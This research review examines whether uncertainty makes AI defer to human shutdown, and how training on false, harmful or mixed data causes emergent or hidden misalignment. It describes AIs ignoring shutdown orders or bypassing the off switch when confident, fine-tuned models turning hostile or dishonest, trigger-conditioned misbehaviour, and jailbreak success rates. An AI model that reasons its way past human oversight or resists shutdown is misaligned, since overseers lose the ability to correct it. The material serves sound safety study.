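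Milli and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally and checks whether its model can explain each order on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With ten such orders, this improved results when features were missing from the model and did no harm when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

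### Is uncertainty about goals enough?

Neth shows that even a small amount of human error can stop an AI from deferring. In a version of Russell's hotel example, an assistant named Rob thinks that booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking.

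Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. With the same confidence, the AI in the ±10 example would tolerate 10% human error. Rob would tolerate less because he thinks a hotel Alice dislikes would leave her only 5 worse off on average, while refusing one she would like would leave her 45 worse off. So an AI will ask less often when it underestimates the harm it might do, which is when people most need it to ask.

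One reply is that Rob is right not to defer. If his beliefs about Alice are sensible and her answers are unreliable, she is better off when he books without asking her. Neth accepts this, but the off-switch game was attractive because the AI would defer even if developers hadn't specified human values correctly. If deference depends on the AI's starting beliefs about those values, developers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth's high-stakes example, also from Russell, is an AI that carries out a plan to stop climate change without asking and permanently turns the sky orange.

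Neth rejects a fix that looks simple on paper, which is to hide human error from the AI. An AI that believed people never gave misleading answers would set e to zero and defer whenever it had any doubt. But developers would be unlikely to use such an AI, because many useful tasks require an accurate model of human psychology. A false model of people can also itself make an AI fail to defer, as it does when features are missing. And an AI that trusted every answer would let even a toddler switch it off.

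Uncertainty doesn't help if the mistake is in the goal itself. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines an AI whose reward function has a 10% chance of containing a wrong sign, unknown to the AI. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, and the AI ignores an order to shut down because its faulty reward function favours carrying on. The most anyone can gain from the game is 2, so a 5% chance of losing 50 makes the AI not worth running. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown order, the person can guarantee an average gain of 0.9. But the hard-coding fails if the AI can avoid the situation in which people could give the order.

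Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified piece of shutdown code, because it is easier to get right than an AI's whole model of human values. He leaves open how to stop a capable AI from avoiding that code.

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, argue that an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it has learned what they can tell it. They call this problem fully updated deference. Scott Alexander illustrates it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. When people try to shut it down, they argue that it should defer to them because it is still unsure about the colour. It asks them for their favourite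 colour, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips. If the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

Russell replied that an AI would reach such a position only if its designers had ruled out the truth by giving zero probability to every goal except paperclips of some colour. An AI that began with a wide range of possibilities would keep asking permission and acting cautiously while it learned. If it ended up with a slightly wrong goal and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than if they had pursued their goals unaided.

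Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop listening once it expected further evidence not to be worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. He thinks that any learning rule we currently know how to write down would by then have settled on something far from human values. Alexander didn't say who was right, but he thought the disagreement depended on whether the AI's model of what people want can be wrong in a way that evidence can't correct.

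Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that it can, at least if behaviour is the only evidence. Russell's reply works if the AI's assumptions about how people's wants lead to their actions are roughly right. Little is then lost if the AI stops deferring once it has learned everything, because it knows what people want and is trying to bring it about. But the off switch matters most when those assumptions are wrong, which is also when the AI's uncertainty gives the least protection.

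### Not knowing what people want and not knowing the facts

The off-switch game needs an AI that is unsure of people's goals. Leaving documents out of its training data would mostly make it ignorant of facts, and the two kinds of ignorance affect deference differently. An AI can know exactly what someone wants and still make a disastrous choice because it doesn't know a fact that the person knows.

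Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed the game so that the AI and the person each know things that the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

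| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives the pair an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The AI here does best to bypass the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI's only goal is to help.

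Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. They also found that making the AI less informed can make it defer less, although the first two results might suggest that it would always defer at least as much.

Suppose an assistant handles harmless requests alone and asks a person about doubtful ones, then loses the information that lets it tell them apart. If most requests are harmless, and a person who can't see the details would refuse many of them, the assistant may do best to stop asking about either kind. Giving the person more information, or letting the person and the assistant exchange a few words, can also make the assistant defer less. These results assume a single decision and a flawless human, so we can't use them to estimate how often the reversal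 would happen in practice. They do mean that developers can't count on ignorance of facts to make an AI more deferential.

### Humility without ignorance

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a superintelligence could be modest without being ignorant. In his short blog essay *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he proposes designing it to be humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning that it seeks others' support before it acts.

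He compares it to a professor teaching Kant. The professor knows far more than the undergraduates and could win any argument with them, but can still accept that a student may be right about a passage. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees. A superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence with the opposite view.

For Schwitzgebel, being cautious often means not doing what one thinks is best. He objects to decision theories on which everyone should bring about whatever outcome they calculate to be better. Under such a theory, if 99% of people think a drastic step would be a mistake, a dissenter who can take it alone should go ahead. A cautious AI would test its plan on a small scale, watch how others reacted, and reconsider. It could consult other AIs as well as people, and it would present both sides of an argument instead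 of manipulating its listeners.

In the worked example, Schwitzgebel would change the AI's rule for choosing and leave its knowledge alone. An AI that is 95% sure of its plan, facing people who err 10% of the time, expects 9 points from acting and 8.5 from deferring. By the reasoning of the off-switch game, it should act. A cautious AI would defer and accept the expected loss of half a point. This seems better than keeping the AI ignorant, which also makes it worse at everything else.

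But Schwitzgebel says only that we could "probably" build such an AI, and he doesn't describe how to train it. The professor is also a weaker model than it first appears, because imagining an equally brilliant opponent gives a superintelligence a reason to doubt itself but little reason to listen to humans, who are in the undergraduates' position. And an AI that needs people's approval has a motive to manipulate them into giving it, so the proposal depends heavily on the rule against manipulation.

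Schwitzgebel also draws on ancient Daoism to imagine a superintelligence that sees humans as a nature lover sees wild animals, valuing their lives as they are and not interfering. In the comments, Jared Harris welcomed the professor's kind of humility but worried that the Daoist kind could lead an AI to preserve humans like scenery, regardless of their wishes, or to manage them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel said he was inclined to agree. A later, anonymous comment argued that the nature lover's attitude would give an AI almost unlimited licence to experiment on us. Nature lovers do cull deer and fence off habitats without the animals' consent. Of Schwitzgebel's three qualities, the need for other people's support protects best against this, because an AI could be humble and cautious and still manage us without our consent.

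### An AI with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, an alternative to limiting an AI's knowledge, would avoid the off-switch problem by having no goals. Without goals, it would have no reason to resist shutdown, however little it trusted the judgment of the people controlling the switch.

Bengio describes an early version of the idea in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit equally well, which can make a model confidently wrong. Bengio would have the AI keep track of every plausible explanation. Each one starts with a probability that halves for every extra bit needed to write it down, then gains or loses probability according to how well it accounts for the data. To judge an action, the AI would multiply each explanation's probability by the chance of serious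 harm if that explanation were true, and reject the action if any result exceeded a threshold. For example, if an explanation had a 5% chance of being true, and using a new chemical would have an 80% chance of poisoning a city if it were, the result would be 4%. With a 1% threshold, the AI would not use the chemical.

This is humility about explanations, and it requires more knowledge. Bengio considers a missing explanation the most serious kind of error, because the AI can't account for a danger it has never thought of. He wants it to read the whole scientific literature so that it would notice any harm that a sound human theory predicts. He also thinks that an AI that guards against other AIs must be at least as smart as they are, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

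*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the current design, in which a generator produces hypotheses and arguments and an estimator assigns them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, since it can reject a misleading argument from the generator. Before training the AI, the developers would label claims in the text with their sources. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", even though the claim is false. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the AI would learn more about the people who make such claims without coming to believe what they say.

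The training would also never reward the estimator for the effects of its answers on the world. This is hard because a forecast can change what it forecasts. A prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, and an AI rewarded for accuracy might learn to make predictions that come true because it made them. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask the estimator how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, and repeat this for other answers. They say that checking its replies to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

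Bengio launched LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing the system, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 his team released a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). According to LawZero's summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the predictor could cause serious harm only if it were dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. Nothing in the training encourages such dishonesty, and the training penalises the inaccuracy it would involve, so under the stated conditions it is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

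The argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, occasional honest mistakes, or more capable agents that people might build on top of the predictor. Those agents matter because much of the demand is for AI that acts. Even with the Scientist AI as a guard, such an agent would still have goals and might still have reasons to avoid being switched off.

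The team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

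## What happens when a model is taught things that are false?

Neth rejected the idea of hiding human error from an AI, partly because a false picture of people can backfire. Experiments on language models point to a broader problem, because a model that learns wrong answers in one subject can start to behave badly in unrelated ones.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues reported the first clear case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad or wrong examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misalignment did not appear after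 fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

The model misbehaved only occasionally. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), and 7.5% of GPT-4o's answers to eight test questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The worst answers came when the model was offered one wish or asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. Their own model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

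Wrong advice is a closer match to taught falsehoods than code with a security hole, which is harmful rather than false. Turner and colleagues built three collections of such advice, covering medicine, finance and extreme sports, that many later studies use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the medical answers as dangerous but plausible.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, maths and science. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any subject made it misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme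 and counterfeiting.

The researchers also looked for a cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many simpler patterns, and compared the patterns before and after training. One pattern that became more active seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, so it can get better at giving wrong answers by imitating the sort of person who gives them, and that sort of person may behave badly in other ways too.

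### Wrong answers that harm nobody

Much of this advice would hurt anyone who followed it, so it's hard to tell whether the falsehood or the harm did the damage. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write the answers, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. These examples come from a small model in the study:

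| Question | Correct answer | Least wrong level | Middle level | Most wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 90% of half of 240? | 108 | 110 | 324 | 240 |
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Madrid | London | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The scale is rough. The answer 240 is closer to correct than 324, but the working behind it contained more mistakes. It also isn't obvious why London should be more wrong than Madrid.

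The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on each level of each subject, and other copies on correct answers for comparison. They asked the models unrelated questions, including those from Betley and colleagues. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on the mildest maths errors and more than 60% after training on the worst. The trend was the same for the other subjects, and for a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Scores on a general knowledge test mostly held up, so the training had not simply made the models less capable overall.

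Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspected that the damage depended on how strongly the model disbelieved what it was learning. "Belief" here is shorthand for two measurements. The first was the probability the model gave to each answer on a multiple-choice test, where the options were the true answer and one false answer from each level of wrongness. The second was the score from a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate how strongly the model represents a statement as true.

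The less the original model believed an answer, the more misaligned it became after training on answers like it. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on Betley's questions, and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote wrong answers when it had to produce its own, but it still gave the true ones a higher probability when they appeared in a list. Similarly, the small models that Davidson and colleagues trained on invented facts still accepted an old answer after learning to give a new one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that this kind of gap between a model's answers and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment.

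### Changing a single fact

Developers are unlikely to train a product on the claim that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico, but they do update individual facts. When an update contradicts a model's earlier training, the model cannot distinguish a true update from a false one.

The second experiment therefore changed one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 facts that Qwen clearly represented as true, such as the result of the Brexit referendum and the legalisation of cannabis in Germany. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions and had a model produce three sets of answers. One set was true, and the other two asserted the same falsehood, for example that Britain voted to stay in the European Union.

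The researchers prompted the model differently for each of the two false sets. For one, they told it to answer incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained models saw only ordinary questions and answers.

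Both kinds of training produced models that asserted the falsehood, but for 11 of the 12 facts the coherent story did less harm on both sets of questions. The exception was a fact about mitochondria, where it did less harm on Betley's questions but the two versions tied on the other set. The difference was large for Pluto and the world's largest ocean, but tiny for some recent events, such as the writer Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

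The researchers used the probe to measure how strongly each model still represented the true version as truer than the false one. Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that still represented the true version as truer while asserting the false one were the most misaligned. The correlation between this measure and misalignment on Betley's questions was 0.96, excluding the Pluto model, which was more misaligned than the trend predicted. Most of the models trained on the story represented the false version as truer.

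### Does the gap cause the misalignment?

A correlation across a dozen facts can't settle this, because the facts differ in other ways. For example, a false answer about the largest ocean sounds like a joke or a lie, while one about a recent Nobel Prize could be an honest mistake.

The comparison between the two kinds of training is better evidence because both teach the same falsehood, but the wording of the answers also differed. A program that only counted words could tell the two sets of answers apart 89% of the time, although it did little better than chance on a fact it had not seen. A model told to deceive may write in a slightly deceitful way, and a model trained on its answers may learn to act like a liar as well as learning the claim. This fits the explanation from Wang and colleagues, and it doesn't require a gap between what the trained model says and what it believes. When the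 probe measured the same remaining belief in the truth after both kinds of training, the story still tended to do less harm, so belief can't be the whole explanation.

The probe results are also hard to reconcile. In the first experiment, the most misaligned models were those trained on the answers that were most wrong, and the probe was least able to distinguish their wrong answers from the truth. In the second, the most misaligned models were those in which the probe could still distinguish the two. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues count both as internal inconsistency, because in the first experiment the probe results conflicted with the multiple-choice results. Internal inconsistency needs a sharper definition before anyone can test the idea properly, since it can currently accommodate both results.

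The researchers started with 20 facts but dropped eight because they concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had no true belief to contradict. Those eight could provide a better test. If misalignment comes from the gap between what the model believes and what it is taught, teaching it falsehoods about those events should cause little misalignment, even with answers written under instructions to deceive. If the deceitful style is the cause, there should be about as much misalignment as before. The researchers left this test for future work.

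The study has other limitations that matter for training on deliberately flawed knowledge. All its experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. None used full fine-tuning or training on synthetic documents, which can implant beliefs to different depths. The experiments also did not include models that reason step by step, or any models outside the Qwen and Gemma families.

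Screening the data would not have revealed the problem. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most about 2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge of harm, flagged about 1%. Both flagged at least three-quarters of the overtly bad medical and financial advice. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty, showed that both kinds of dataset contained falsehoods, but not which kind would do more damage. Ordinary alignment tests on the finished model still work in this case because the misbehaviour is broad enough for them to detect.

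### How often it happens

Bad training data does not always cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. Larger models generally became more misaligned, which is a bad sign for training a superintelligence this way, though Schreiber and Goldstein warn that one or two very large models may account for most of the correlation.

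A model's size matters less when the training data are wrong advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. More than 95% of its answers were acceptable at first, but roughly 45% were misaligned after it was trained on about 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice.

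Some wrong examples do more damage than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each example contributed to the bad behaviour, then retrained the model with a fifth of them removed. Removing the most influential fifth cut the misalignment rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. Training on a random 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, did as much harm as training on all of them.

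Clearly wrong and overconfident examples tended to have more influence, which loosely agrees with *Knowingly Wrong*, but these qualities explained only part of the difference in influence. Wang and colleagues even found that subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. Their scoring may partly explain this, because it counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and obvious errors led to more absurd answers. The most influential examples also varied from model to model. A developer who wanted to teach errors safely would therefore have trouble identifying harmless ones in advance, and could not rely on a list that worked for another model.

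Stopping training early can help prevent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, models had usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight of the 40 steps, and its broader behaviour was still normal. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, stopping in time preserved at least 90% of what the model learned of the task. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders stop GPT-4o's training partway, so they used a much lower learning rate for that model, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of task performance.

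Early stopping worked badly for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after only 39% of the training progress on average, and avoiding it always meant giving up more than 10% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because reckless medical advice has so much in common with their test questions about safety and harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, in most cases, the better a model learned its narrow training data, the more misaligned it became. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none meaningfully reduced misalignment without making the model learn the data less well.

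Most of these experiments used errors written by other language models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also collected human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers misaligned the models, but so did training on the most popular answers, to a lesser degree. Some of the harm may have come from the forum's style, or from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So it is still unclear how much harm ordinary human mistakes do.

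### Mixing falsehoods with sound data

A developer who wanted to teach an AI a few falsehoods would probably mix them with a much larger amount of ordinary text. On standard tests, this seems to limit misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, only one of which was significantly misaligned.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing harmful training data with harmless data can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but about 9% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

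The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of its training data. When the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code, 22% of answers were misaligned if insecure code made up 20% of the training data, and 25% were if it made up 90%.

Training on good data afterwards had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation, but the model still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code. They also retested insecure code presented as teaching material, which had seemed safe in the original study. GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave misaligned answers when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

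Suppose a developer taught a model a few false claims about virology to prevent misuse. The model might pass every general safety test and behave badly only when someone brought up viruses. To catch the problem, the developer would have to think to test the model on virology, and virologists would be the most likely to discover it.

### Outdated names and other harmless details

Training a model on even harmless details can change how it answers questions about other subjects. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a series of experiments on what they called weird generalization. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, in which a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

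People once used the old bird names, so they are not exactly false. But they are much more common in 19th-century writing than in modern writing, so a model can learn to produce them by imitating someone from that period. That person would also be wrong about medicine and might hold views about women and foreigners that no developer wanted. A model trained on narrow, outdated knowledge might therefore acquire traits beyond the gaps and errors its developers intended.

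In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test without fine-tuning. They gave OLMo 3 models a prompt containing about 100 innocuous biographical details, such as a dog's name, which together pointed to a historical figure. When the figure was Hitler, the largest model gave his name about 90% of the time through most of its pretraining. It was much less consistent on harder questions, such as who his doctor was.

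To find out how common such side effects could be, Ye and colleagues searched automatically for ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 questions and answers that would make a small model show an unrelated behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. They found 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, and many also affected larger models. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data predicted its side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

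The search selected these datasets for their side effects, so their number doesn't show how often ordinary datasets have them. But such side effects do occur by accident. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained its model Claude Opus 4.7 on business-skills data that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

### From fine-tuning to deliberately flawed training

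These experiments give little support to the idea that errors would make an AI safer. They show that learning false answers can make a model hostile or dishonest, but they don't test whether it helps the model understand why people make mistakes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted an AI with human flaws to be weaker and easier to control, but the models in *Knowingly Wrong* kept most of their general knowledge while their behaviour got worse.

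If the proposed cause is right, teaching a model a falsehood may damage its alignment if the model doesn't accept it. The damage seems to be smaller if the model does accept it, but the model will then sincerely act on it. If the falsehood is a wrong dose, a patient might die. A convincing falsehood also needs a coherent story around it, which means teaching more falsehoods. And a superintelligence might later work out the truth, so a conflict between what it was taught and what it believes could arise long after training.

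Training on records of human error should be safer, because a model can learn from mistakes that are labeled as mistakes without asserting anything false. But none of these experiments trained a model on large numbers of corrected mistakes. The closest one used code presented as teaching material. That label helped on ordinary tests but did not remove the hidden problem that Dubiński and colleagues found.

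Leaving knowledge out of training from the beginning creates no obvious contradiction either. Training a model to deny or withhold something it already knows is a different case, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list it among those they have not tested.

All this evidence comes from changing models that had already learned a great deal. A model pretrained on flawed text would have no earlier knowledge for the errors to contradict and no safety training to lose. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained very small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights assigned 59% of the probability to the right ones, where 50% would mean no preference, and smaller models showed no preference.

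Models of every size generally failed to favour the right solution when the errors followed a consistent false rule, although one kind of false rule was an exception. So a model trained on a consistent falsehood from the start may learn it as well as it learns the truth. Krestnikov did not measure alignment, and models this small could hardly hold a conversation. But if misalignment comes from a model asserting what it represents as false, a falsehood learned this way might cause less misalignment.

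The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the stage of pretraining. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from many points in OLMo 3's pretraining on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly as pretraining progressed. A result from a finished model may therefore not hold for an earlier version of the same model.

Pretraining might still produce the same kind of gap, because the facts in real text are connected. A false date for one battle will conflict with biographies, treaties and the dates of other battles. Unless the developers also rewrote all of those, the model would learn the false date along with plenty of evidence against it.

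## Is it safer to hide bad material from a model or to show it as bad?

A developer who plants no falsehoods still has to decide what to do with the bad text already on the web, such as insults, scams, lies and stories about murderous robots. Developers usually delete it before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model from late 2026 whose developers filtered out sexual content and personal data, and plan more specific filters for individual harms.

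Language models learn to write the kind of text they are trained on, so deleting bad text from the training data may make them less likely to produce it. But a model trained on very few insults may also fail to recognize when it writes one. Some researchers therefore keep the bad material and train the model to recognize it as bad, either during pretraining or afterwards.

### Training on an abusive forum

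In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and mixed in text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of 4chan text across models from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. Nothing in the training data marked the 4chan posts as bad.

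They expected the posts to help because of how networks store concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. The researchers measured how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

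Each v is a vector of length 1, so the overlap is 0 for two vectors at right angles and 1 for two along the same line. In a preliminary experiment, tiny networks had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, where at least one pair must overlap by √(8/44), or about 0.43, or more. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and the difference shrank as the rare patterns became more common.

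Entanglement matters when developers steer a model by shifting its internal activity away from an unwanted direction as it writes. If the direction for toxicity were close to the one for anatomy, for example, steering away from toxicity would also damage the model's answers about the body.

Results from the billion-weight models fitted this account. Classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The 4chan-trained model also had more components whose activity identified toxic text especially well, which helps with steering because the researchers steered only the best 30.

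Their main comparison used the model trained with 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts are collections of text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations, and the scores run from 0 to 100. The last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text:

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
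| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, but with steering it was less toxic. The results for strong steering exaggerate this benefit because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's. Comparing models with similar prediction errors is fairer. On ToxiGen, the benefit is still large, since the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and also predicted text better. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the benefit nearly disappears. The 4chan model with medium steering scored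 14.3, while the clean model with strong steering scored 13.3 at almost the same prediction error.

Adding more 4chan text stopped helping at about 10%. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on ToxiGen fell to 38.9 for the clean model, 27.5 with 10% 4chan text and 26.9 with 15%, but only to 29.3 with 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 4chan text never improved the score by more than two points. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

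Training on 4chan text also made a steered model somewhat harder to jailbreak. Automated attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against its counterpart trained without 4chan text. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time against both. Relying on steering is a drawback for models that anyone can download, because a user who switches it off gets a model more toxic than one trained without the 4chan posts.

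These models were small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens. None of the later studies described here repeats the experiment at a larger scale, but several test the same idea on other kinds of bad text.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

A model that is told it is an AI assistant may behave like the AIs it has read about, many of which lie, scheme or kill people. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

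They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The invented documents covered some of these scenarios, and the researchers held others back. The figures show how often the models chose the bad option:

| Training text | Covered scenarios | Held-back scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
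|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Discussion of AI removed, plus well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% | 7% |

In the last column, the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Removing discussion of AI from the training data helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both was only slightly better than adding the examples alone. The good examples often showed an AI considering a bad option and rejecting it, so they partly showed bad conduct as bad. But no model was trained on good examples that left out the rejected options, so we can't tell how much including them contributed.

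The filter was a crude word list that removed about 9% of documents, including many that only used technical terms such as "transformers". The filtered model also gave more manipulative and callous answers on a personality test than the unfiltered one. The researchers suspect that it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to chance.

The third row of the table comes closest to replicating the 4chan result. The model trained with extra stories about badly behaved AIs chose the bad option less often after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest the same explanation, that early exposure made bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. But when they added such stories only during the last tenth or hundredth of training, the post-trained models chose the bad option more than 40% of the time. They trained each model only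 once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

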